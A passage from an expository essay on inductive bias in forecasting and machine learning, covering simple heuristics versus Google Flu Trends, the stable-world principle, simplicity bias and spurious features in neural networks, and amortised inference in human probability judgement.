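| Same point in the previous year | 0.73 | not reported |

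The heuristic's average error was about half of Google's, and it was more accurate than Google in most weeks in all ten regions of the country.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues propose three causes. Google's model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it missed a summer outbreak, whereas the heuristic needed only a week to catch up. The first two versions of Google's model also became less accurate the longer they were in use, while the heuristic's error stayed fairly constant. Finally, news reports may have prompted healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, which doesn't affect a rule based on visits to doctors. Curiosity is probably the weakest explanation, since a burst of news coverage can't easily account for two years of overestimates.

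### Simplicity or fresh data?

Fresh data seem to have mattered much more than simplicity in this case, although the researchers present the result as a success for simple rules over big data. The heuristic was simpler than Google's model, but it also used last week's official figure, which Google's model did not. The other two rows of the table help separate these explanations. The regression is more complex than the heuristic but uses the same fresh figure, and it did equally well. On the initial figures, which are what a forecaster would have had, its mean error was slightly lower, although the heuristic did better on a measure based on the median week. The rule based on the previous year is as simple as the recency heuristic, with no parameters, but its error was nearly twice Google's.

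Kandula and Shaman give further evidence for this. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each week, it used Google's estimates for that week and the previous three, plus the three latest official figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the winter of 2012–13, when Google's errors were largest. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own initial report for the same week, which came out days later. A model much more complicated than Google's could therefore have avoided the worst failures, as long as it received recent figures.

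Google search data still improved flu estimates when models were constantly re-estimated. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* compared two such models, one using only past flu levels and the other also using Google's estimates. Adding Google's estimates reduced the mean absolute error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the models learned from.

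The econometrician Jennifer Castle explains why last week's figure is so useful. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), she argues that the important property is adaptability, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues have confused with simplicity. Suppose a quantity varies around a constant mean, with independent noise of variance σ² each week, and one week the mean jumps by an amount δ without anyone noticing. A fixed model keeps predicting the old mean, even if it was perfect before. The recency heuristic misses the jump once, and from then on its predictions reflect the new mean. It pays for this in every ordinary week, because it copies last week's noise into its prediction, which doubles the variance of its error. The expected squared errors are:

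| | Fixed model | Recency heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Each week before the jump | σ² | 2σ² |
| The week of the jump | σ² + δ² | 2σ² + δ² |
| Each week after the jump | σ² + δ² | 2σ² |

After the jump, the heuristic is better if δ is larger than σ. Whether it is better overall depends on how often such jumps happen. If the mean jumps by 3σ after 100 quiet weeks, the fixed model's total error remains lower until the fourteenth week of the new regime. If such a jump happened once every ten years, a fixed model re-estimated within a few weeks of the jump would be the better choice. Recent data are more useful for predicting flu than they are in this example, because flu levels in one week are closely related to levels in the next.

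As Castle points out, the heuristic always lags behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, from 2 to 4 to 8, it predicts 4 when the true number is 8, and its next prediction will also be half the true number. It also doesn't account for regular patterns, such as fewer reports at weekends, and can't be used to estimate what would happen under a different policy.

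In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. In the example, it adds the last increase of 2 to the last figure of 4 and predicts 6, which is still too low but closer. On the flu data, this rule and a version that repeats only 44% of the last change were slightly more accurate than plain recency in absolute terms. In percentage terms, plain recency was more accurate than the full-change rule and came within one point of the 44% version.

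Castle and her critics also disagree about overfitting. She argues that strict selection prevents it, since a significance threshold of 0.0001 lets through, on average, only one of 10,000 candidate variables that have no real connection to the outcome. Her critics object that Google's model failed even though it cut 50 million search terms down to 45. The same threshold would let through 5,000 of 50 million irrelevant terms, so it would have to be far stricter. Even a stricter threshold would remove only chance correlations. Searches about basketball rose and fell with the flu every winter, so they would pass any test on the training data.

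The reply therefore separates out-of-sample testing, where the training and test cases come from the same population, from out-of-population testing, where they don't. Overfitting shows up in out-of-sample tests, but a surprise such as swine flu can show up only in out-of-population tests.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer and his colleagues conclude from cases like this one that complex algorithms work well in stable situations with plenty of data, while simple heuristics tend to work better if the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. Gigerenzer has called this the stable-world principle, and the flu paper calls it the unstable-world principle. His *Psychological AI* contrasts well-defined problems such as chess and Go with ill-defined situations that can change unexpectedly.

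In a 1998 survey of forecasting, William Sherden concluded that economists beat simple rules at predicting very stable quantities, such as government spending, but lost to them on volatile ones, such as interest rates. A simple rule also did well in retail. Managers often need to know which past customers are still active, and many assume that anyone who hasn't bought anything for about nine months has left. *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) reports a test of this rule against a statistical model of buying and leaving. The rule classified 83% of a clothing company's customers correctly, against 75% for the model, and 77% of an airline's customers, against 74%. For a music retailer, the two tied at 77%.

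But these cases mix two kinds of uncertainty. Forecasters can be uncertain because they have few observations, or because the world may change. Another of Brighton's examples involves only the first kind. It compares two methods of inferring where a Maryland burglar lived from the locations of his 15 burglaries. One method took the average location. The other calculated a probability for every spot on the map, assuming that burglars are less likely to strike the further they are from home. With all 15 locations, the second method was almost exactly right and the first was about 1.5 km off. With fewer than nine, the average was closer. The burglar's habits were the same throughout, so the simple method was more accurate with few locations only because it had lower variance. Low variance gives no protection against a change in the world, because even a rule with no parameters can depend on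 a regularity that disappears.

The historian Allan Lichtman predicts US presidential elections by tallying 13 yes-or-no statements about matters such as the economy and foreign policy. If six or more count against the party in the White House, he predicts that it will lose. He developed the rule from the elections of 1860 to 1980 and has kept it fixed since 1984. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite it as a success for heuristics, writing that its predictions had been correct for every election since then, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton.

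In 2024, Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and he admitted he had been wrong after Trump's victory, as The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024) reports. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* also disputes that his 2016 prediction was a success. Lichtman had picked Al Gore in 2000 and Trump in 2016, and no single standard makes both predictions correct, because Gore won only the popular vote and Trump won only the presidency.

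One miss in eleven elections proves little about Lichtman's rule. FOX 5 NY's *Predictor Allan Lichtman was wrong about Trump's win* reports that he explained the miss by telling a television station that his system depends on a "rational, pragmatic electorate", which misinformation had shattered. If he is right, this was concept shift, meaning that the same 13 answers no longer went with the same result. But he offered the explanation only after the election, and a similar one could excuse almost any miss. His explanation also shows why the stable-world principle is too broad. Lichtman's rule is very simple, but nothing in it responds to a change in how people vote.

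Complex methods can also be adaptable. In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the flu study tested the heuristic against only one machine-learning system and no standard epidemic models. They point to "global" models, which learn from many time series at once and can therefore be more complex with less risk of overfitting. A global model of an epidemic could learn how outbreaks develop in regions the disease reached early and apply this to regions the disease reaches later. Global models were among the top entries in the M4 competition, which compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old, simple technique that gives recent observations more weight.

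The principle is hard to apply to a modern AI forecaster. A language model with a search tool has billions of parameters, but it can also read this morning's news before it answers. Google Flu Trends did not use the previous week's official figures and had no way to detect that its estimates had been too high for months. To judge how an AI system will cope with an unstable world, it is more useful to ask what recent information it receives, and whether its learned biases let it act on that information, than how complex it is.

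### Knowing which strategy to use

According to the idea of ecological rationality, people should match their strategy to their environment, but to do that they have to know which environment they are in. Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia made this point in 2007, when they compared heuristics with linear models across many environments. Heuristics are easy to apply, but people need knowledge to tell when to apply them. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that simple and complex models each do better under some conditions, and say that research should map those conditions.

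*Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) provides part of such a map. It lists properties that affect how well heuristics work, including the number of options as well as the sample sizes and cue weights discussed earlier. But a forecaster has to estimate most of these properties from data, often from the same small sample that made a heuristic attractive. Hertwig and colleagues treat how people learn the structure of their environment as an open question.

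A forecaster could try to avoid the problem by using whichever strategy has made the smaller errors so far. In the example of the jump, the forecaster would use the fixed model for the 100 quiet weeks and keep using it for about three months after it stopped working. Counting only the last few weeks would make the switch faster, but the forecaster would then sometimes abandon a good model after a run of bad luck. How far back to look is an assumption about how quickly the world changes, and past data can support it only if the pace of change stays the same. Choosing a strategy is therefore also an inductive problem, and the bias in that choice may not fit the world either.

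The people choosing may also follow a bad rule. The reply describes Google as following a heuristic of using more data and making the model more complex when a model fails. This can be sensible in a stable world, where the model may have failed because it left something out. It didn't help Google Flu Trends, whose mean absolute error was 0.38 percentage points both over the whole period and when the researchers left out the time before the first update.

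Combining forecasts makes the choice of model less important. Ben Taieb and Taylor cite two systems that combined several influenza models, both reportedly more accurate than the individual models. Each model can be weighted by its past accuracy, but a new disease provides little data for setting the weights. For COVID-19, a large American project took a simple average of its contributing teams' forecasts. This is a form of tallying, though the forecasts themselves are often complex. Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, but if every model has learned from the same calm period, they may all be wrong in the same way when it ends.

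### Which environment counts?

If a strategy is good or bad only relative to an environment, someone also has to decide where that environment begins and ends. Kandula and Shaman compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with the CDC's initial reports, using the final figures as the truth. Google's mean squared error was about 1.4 times that of the initial reports in the 2009–10 season and about 33 times as large in 2012–13. A person who thinks of the environment as a typical flu season will judge the system much less harshly than one who includes the winter of 2012–13.

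Defining the environment more narrowly doesn't solve the problem. If each week counts as a separate environment, the best strategy is whichever one happened to give the right answer that week, and calling it "rational" adds no information. If the environment includes every logically possible world, weighted equally, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no strategy is better than another. Useful definitions fall between these extremes, but data alone don't determine which one to use.

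Brighton avoids part of this difficulty by making modest claims. When he calls a heuristic ecologically rational, he means that it made smaller prediction errors than certain rivals on a certain task, not that it is the best possible heuristic. He thinks that problems such as regulating banks or choosing investments may have no true probability distribution that would define a best answer. He gives the same reply to critics who want a Bayesian explanation of why a heuristic works, since such an explanation assumes that someone knows the probabilities in the environment.

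This describes past contests well. It is less helpful to someone choosing a strategy for next year, because past success is evidence only if next year resembles the past. Brighton doesn't need to know the full distribution, but he does need to assume something about what will stay the same.

Philosophers face a similar question about justified belief. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Whether a process does so depends on the environment, and critics have long asked which environments count. The theory is externalist, meaning that whether people are justified can depend on facts they cannot know. Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, observes that most accounts of ecological rationality are also externalist. He proposes a non-externalist version and argues that it keeps many of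 their advantages while avoiding their main problems.

In early 2009, a health official had good reason to trust Google Flu Trends, which had just passed a test on a season it had not been trained on. Relying on it was already a mistake on an externalist view if the relevant environment included the coming pandemic, but it could be reasonable on a view that considers only the evidence available at the time. Even on the second view, the same official would have had less excuse in 2013, after more than a year of estimates that were nearly always too high.

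## Which patterns do neural networks prefer to learn?

Developers usually don't know what rule a neural network has learned, because an enormous number of functions fit the training data and nobody chooses among them by hand. Networks are far more likely to learn the simple ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. This helps when the simple pattern still holds after deployment, but does harm when the pattern is a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training through a correlation that may not hold elsewhere.

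### What counts as simple

Researchers have no agreed measure of a network's simplicity. Some compress a list of the network's outputs and count the bits, and others measure how much the output changes between inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, take the second approach. They blend one training example gradually into another, record the network's output along the way, and fit a polynomial to it. An output that changes almost linearly needs only low-degree terms, while one that swings up and down needs high-degree terms. The "effective degree" is the average degree of the terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. If the coefficient is 3 for the first-degree term, 1 for the fifth-degree term and zero for the rest, the effective degree is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4, or 2.

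Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using 27 combinations of settings. The effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. When they added a penalty on high-degree terms during training, networks predicted new cases better, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. Both results mainly concern new cases from the training distribution, where a simple function can do well by relying on a spurious feature.

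### The bias of untrained networks

One way to find out where the bias comes from is to set a network's parameters at random and see which function it computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that random parameters are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that this is probably a more important source of the bias than the training algorithm. However, they could not change the strength of the bias much, so the networks' good predictions might have been due to some other property.

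*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* answers this objection using networks whose bias can be weakened. The researchers used small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, so there are 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Each unit passes its input through a fixed curve, called the activation function. When this is an S-shaped curve called tanh, drawing the initial parameters from a wider range makes complex functions more common.

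The researchers trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. Strongly biased networks predicted simple target functions well. Weakly biased networks did much worse on the same targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones.

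Even the weakly biased networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. This was still not enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions of complexity K, measured in bits, grows as 2ᴷ. If a random network computes each of them with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely overall. If the probability falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, the total for each level grows as 2⁰·¹ᴷ. A random network is then about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function with a complexity of 120 bits as one with a complexity of 20 bits. A slightly weaker bias can therefore make a large difference to prediction.

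The study also compared random networks with networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. The researchers predicted the complexity of the trained networks from how often random networks produce functions of each complexity and how likely such functions are to fit the training set. The predictions closely matched the training results. In this setting, SGD gives roughly the same functions as drawing random networks until one fits the data.

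Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also made more errors as the bias weakened. The strongly biased networks' advantage on digits shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels. But these networks were too large for the full calculation, and the study does not rule out that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, adds biases of its own.

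### What the optimiser adds

There is good evidence that neural networks trained with SGD learn simple patterns before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that SGD first learns an essentially linear classifier, then more complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposes that networks first use simple statistics of the data, such as averages, and only later use more complicated relations between inputs.

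*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimiser that developers have used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns features one after another, taking time proportional to 1/s to learn a feature of strength s. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same speed, so it finishes each one in time proportional to √s. If one feature is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker feature as the stronger one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

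They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on handwritten digits, using either SGD or Muon as the optimiser. Each training image also contained a bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. To see which feature the networks relied on, they tested them on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD mostly answered according to the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon mostly according to the pixel. The architecture and training images were the same, so the difference must have come from the optimiser.

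The best optimiser for data with spurious features depends on the data set. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, another common optimiser, resists simplicity bias and generalises better than SGD on data sets with spurious correlations. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the handwriting was then the stronger feature, but that Muon did better once they made the pixel bright enough.

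Learning features one at a time can also help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple mapping, but trained networks on only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35, while the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but did badly on the rest.

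Simplicity bias comes from both the architecture and the optimiser. The architecture maps many of the possible parameter settings to simple functions, and the optimiser affects which functions training reaches first.

### When the simplest feature is spurious

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) showed that the preference can be extreme. One of its tests, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), used images made by joining two pictures. The first class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the second combined a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Larger networks and combinations of several networks gave the same result.

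This doesn't have to reduce accuracy as long as each digit stays paired with the same kind of vehicle. But Shah and colleagues also built a data set in which the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and more complex features allowed better predictions. The networks still used only the simple feature and got 5% of new cases from the same distribution wrong. Tuning SGD's settings did not help.

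How strong does a spurious feature have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model. The label y is either 1 or −1. The first input is β_c·y, a reliable feature of strength β_c. The second is β_s·a, where a equals y with probability α and −y otherwise. If both weights start at zero, each initially grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. For the reliable feature this average is β_c, and for the spurious one it is β_s(2α − 1). The model therefore favours the spurious feature when

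β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

A network can learn a spurious feature before a reliable one if the spurious feature's input signal is large enough. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, its signal needs to be only about 1.11 times as large as the reliable feature's. If it agrees 75% of the time, its signal needs to be twice as large.

### Texture, shape and a disputed test

The best-known example is a preference for texture over shape in image classification. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Standard networks classify by texture in 70–80% of such trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025),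 whereas people classify by shape about 96% of the time. A network with the same architecture learned to use shape when its training images had altered textures, so the architecture did not fix the preference.

Later models' scores were closer to people's. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported that a very large model chose the shape 87% of the time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found scores of 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found lower scores, about 53% to 74%, for models that answer questions about images.

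However, the test has serious flaws. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of its images are hard to recognise. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they correctly named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The score also doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue, because a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams* found that the background affects the score too. Removing the texture around the object raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training on altered textures did.

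In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They shuffled the pieces of an image in a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt an object's overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt its local shape as well, and smoothed the image to reduce texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

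| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Modern training methods greatly reduced this dependence, even with the same architecture. The numbers are approximate, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges. But they are evidence against the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture.

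The preferred features also depended on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on several kinds of data and found that it relied most on local shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images. Texture is a sensible feature for satellite images because fields and residential areas differ more in texture than in outline. The older result still has some support. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that language guidance during training moves them towards shape.

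### The cost of a rule in bits

If training favours simple features, more data should eventually overcome that preference, just as it overcomes a moderately strong prior. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) calculate when this happens by treating learning as compression. Suppose two people have the same N images, and one wants to send the other the labels. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send the extra information needed to determine them exactly. The best rule makes the whole message shortest.

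Describing rule p takes L(p) bits. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 but only about 0.07 bits for q = 0.95. Noise in the labels means that even the true probabilities require some number of bits per label, H. Any other rule requires an additional D(p) bits per label on average, so the expected length of the message is

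L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

Because N × H is the same for every rule, the learner only has to minimise

L(p) + N × D(p)

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. As the number of examples increases, the preferred rule therefore shifts from a simple one, even if it predicts badly, to the most accurate one, however complicated it is.

The most accurate rule in training is not always the most reliable one after deployment. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs taken at several sites. A spurious rule looks for water in the background. A robust rule looks at the bird's features, which are the same everywhere. An environment-specific rule uses small details of the background to work out where the photograph was taken, and then applies whatever correlations hold at that site. It can be the most accurate rule at the training sites and fail at a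 new one. Here are some invented costs:

| Number of examples | Spurious rule: 100 bits + 0.10 per example | Robust rule: 1,000 bits + 0.01 per example | Environment-specific rule: 5,000 bits + 0 per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **200** | 1,010 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | **1,100** | **1,100** | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | **2,000** | 5,000 |
| 400,000 | 40,100 | **5,000** | **5,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 | **5,000** |

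The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.09 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 900/0.09, or 10,000, examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 4,000 bits and saves a further 0.01 bits per example, so it gives the shortest total after 4,000/0.01, or 400,000, examples. The learner favors the robust rule only between these two points, so more data first makes it more robust and later makes it less robust.

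Marty and colleagues call this range a robustness window, and it does not always exist. If the robust rule took more than 4,510 bits to describe, the learner would never select it and would instead switch directly from the spurious rule to the environment-specific one at 49,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can therefore protect against complicated rules that will not last. Collecting data from more varied places seems better where possible. Water in the background would then predict the kind of bird less well, and the learner would have more sites to memorise. If the spurious rule needed 0.19 excess bits per example instead of 0.10, and the environment-specific rule took 9,000 bits instead of 5,000, the window would run from 5,000 to 800,000 examples.

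### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where they could control each feature. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Every image belonged to one of two artificial environments. In the first, digits labelled "at least 5" were red and the others green, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer. The theory predicted that a network would rely on colour when it had few examples and on shape when it had more.

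The other experiment divided the images equally between the environments, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. But the last column of pixels in each image contained a watermark, chosen from 50 random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, and the environment and colour together gave the label exactly. The theory predicted that networks would use shape at first and watermarks once they had enough data.

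To predict the switching points, the researchers needed to measure each rule's complexity in bits. They trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra errors (measured in bits) that the networks made before they had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The researchers then trained new networks on the full data, shuffled one feature at a time among the test images, and recorded how far accuracy fell. A larger fall meant that the network relied more on that feature.

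The networks switched features in the predicted order in both experiments. The researchers then varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks. Across these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was noisier, and they relied on shape for longer when there were more watermarks.

This strongly supports the theory on this task, but the learning speeds behind the predictions were measured on the same kind of network whose behaviour they predicted. The theory can predict which features a network will rely on if we already know how quickly it learns each one, but it does not explain why the network learns some features faster than others.

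The idealised learner switches completely from one set of features to another, whereas the trained networks changed gradually and used both for a while. Outside the laboratory, several features often each partly predict the label, and a network may blend them without any one dominating. The networks tested were all small, with two hidden layers, and used a variant of Adam. Since a rule's complexity depends on the learner, another optimiser could change the points at which networks switch.

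Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large, general dataset, could also move the ends of the window. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes robust rules easier to learn, because the model already contains some of the structure they need. The same should apply to environment-specific rules. If pretraining has taught a model to recognise places from small details, the upper end of the window may come sooner.

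### Tasks that need less simplicity

A strong simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no spurious feature. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bias should help on structured data but probably hurts on more random data. Teney and colleagues let the data determine the activation function and found that standard networks are well suited to classifying images but not to many other tasks.

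Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues replaced it with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. They trained a network with one version of the curve, measured its accuracy on separate data, adjusted the curve, and started again with new initial parameters. The final curve therefore helped many networks generalise on that data set.

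For image classification, the procedure produced a smooth version of ReLU that researchers had already found by trial and error, and it barely improved accuracy. When the same networks had to predict the digit in an image as a number, instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activation functions were irregular and clearly improved accuracy. Predicting a number seems to require sharper changes in the output.

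Predictions from tabular data often need to change sharply too. Demand for electricity may change abruptly from Friday to Saturday, while a small change to a photograph rarely changes what it shows. On 16 tabular data sets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. But the best level of complexity varied between data sets, and ReLU already worked well on some of them.

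The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division. A single activation function learned from all 22 averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Teney and colleagues also tested networks on the images that combine a digit with a photograph. With ReLU, the networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function made them rely more on the photograph, although with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Their results show that changing the architecture can change the bias, but the bright-pixel experiment shows that changing the optimiser can too. Their remedy also required validation images in which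 only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature the network should use.

Image tasks also differ from one another. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text. They measured this bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. After further training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 version with a stronger bias was more accurate on two newer sets of similar photographs, scoring 92.3% instead of 90.2% on one and 87.2% instead of 86.0% on the other.

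The same adjustment made the model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image that are calculated to cause an error. Under one common attack, accuracy was 41% with the original bias and 27% with the stronger one. The stronger bias also tended to reduce accuracy under most other attacks of this type, perhaps because resisting them requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

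The best setting for wildlife photographs from camera traps was closer to the original. Chang and colleagues report that a slightly stronger bias improved ResNet-50's average score on these images, but the whole gain came from photographs like those in training. Its score on the shifted photographs fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. A larger ResNet improved on both. A stronger bias therefore helps slightly under distribution shift in some cases, depending on the model and the images.

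### How this differs from a heuristic

Simplicity bias is similar to the heuristics that beat regression on small samples. Both reduce variance by making many possible patterns unlikely or impossible, and both do best when data are scarce and the world has the right structure. A network that classifies an image by its digit and ignores the vehicle is like someone using take-the-best, who stops at the first cue that separates two cities.

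But take-the-best uses the most valid cue first. A network may start with the easiest feature to learn, even if another is more accurate, as in the data set where the simple feature was wrong 5% of the time. A network can also move to better features as data accumulate, whereas take-the-best never combines its cues.

Proponents of ecological rationality recommend a heuristic for environments with a particular structure, but nobody selected the biases of standard neural networks to suit one environment. According to Teney and colleagues, researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error, largely by improving results on images. Developers now use the same designs for tables, medical scans and text, and how well the biases fit these data is partly luck.

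The difficulty of a problem can give some warning that a network's inductive biases do not fit the world it is deployed in. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on superficial features of the training data. As a test, it proposes training a very small network first. If that network does well on a problem that should be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut, and a larger network may learn it too.

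## What assumptions do models absorb from their training data?

A network has a built-in preference for simple functions, and it also learns biases from its training data. These learned biases depend on what was common in the data, what was rare, and which accidental patterns it contained. They are hard to detect because a model can do its training task almost perfectly without learning the assumptions its developers hoped it would.

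### Going straight from question to answer

Exact Bayesian inference is slow. To diagnose a patient, an exact reasoner would have to consider every possible disease, weigh each by its prior and by how well it explains the symptoms, and then start again for the next patient. Amortised inference avoids most of this work by training one set of network parameters on many questions, until the network can go straight from a question to an approximate answer. *Representations of uncertainty* defines the idea more generally, as sharing computational resources across successive uses of a model.

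A model uses the same parameters for every question, and training adjusts them to reduce the average error. A model with limited capacity therefore does best by being accurate on common kinds of question, even if that makes it less accurate on rare ones. Suppose it gets 2% of common questions and 40% of rare ones wrong, and rare questions make up 5% of the training data. Its overall error is 3.9%. If half the questions after deployment are of the rare kind, its error rises to 21%, even though the correct answers haven't changed.

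### Two opposite mistakes about probability

The cognitive scientist Ishita Dasgupta, in *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, uses amortised inference to explain an old puzzle about human judgement. People in some experiments neglect the base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence is considered, while people in others are conservative and give too little weight to the evidence. Psychologists had treated these as two separate heuristics, but it was unclear how people learned them or why they used one or the other in a given setting.

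Dasgupta argues that whether people use base rates depends on which questions they have met before. Suppose all of a learner's past questions had base rates near 50%, so the evidence decided nearly every case and the learner could ignore base rates with little loss of accuracy. The learner is then asked about a disease that affects 1% of people, given a positive test result that is ten times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones. The probability of disease is about 9%, but a learner that ignores the base rate will estimate 91%.

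Another learner might have seen only weak evidence and widely varying base rates, so it could do well by answering with the base rate. If a disease affects half of all people and the test result is the same as before, this learner will answer 50%, although the correct probability is 91%.

In simulations, a network that had learned to infer in this way reproduced both kinds of mistake. Dasgupta also reports a new experiment and a reanalysis of older data in which people reacted differently to base rates and evidence within a single domain, depending on which questions they had answered earlier. This is better evidence than the simulations because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and people's judgements changed as a result.

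People also reuse particular answers. Someone might estimate how likely a room with a sink is to contain a microwave, and then how likely a room with a sink and a microwave is to contain a toaster. Multiplying the two estimates gives the probability that a room with a sink contains both a microwave and a toaster. In three experiments with questions about natural scenes, people's answers to a second question depended on the structure of the first.

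Reusing earlier computation, or amortisation, is rational in an environment where similar questions keep coming up, but it leads to errors when a question is unlike the earlier ones. Dasgupta argues that neural networks do this implicitly, so they depend heavily on regularities in their training questions, including spurious ones. She therefore recommends studying a network's training data to find out what rule it follows.

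### Sentences that share the same words

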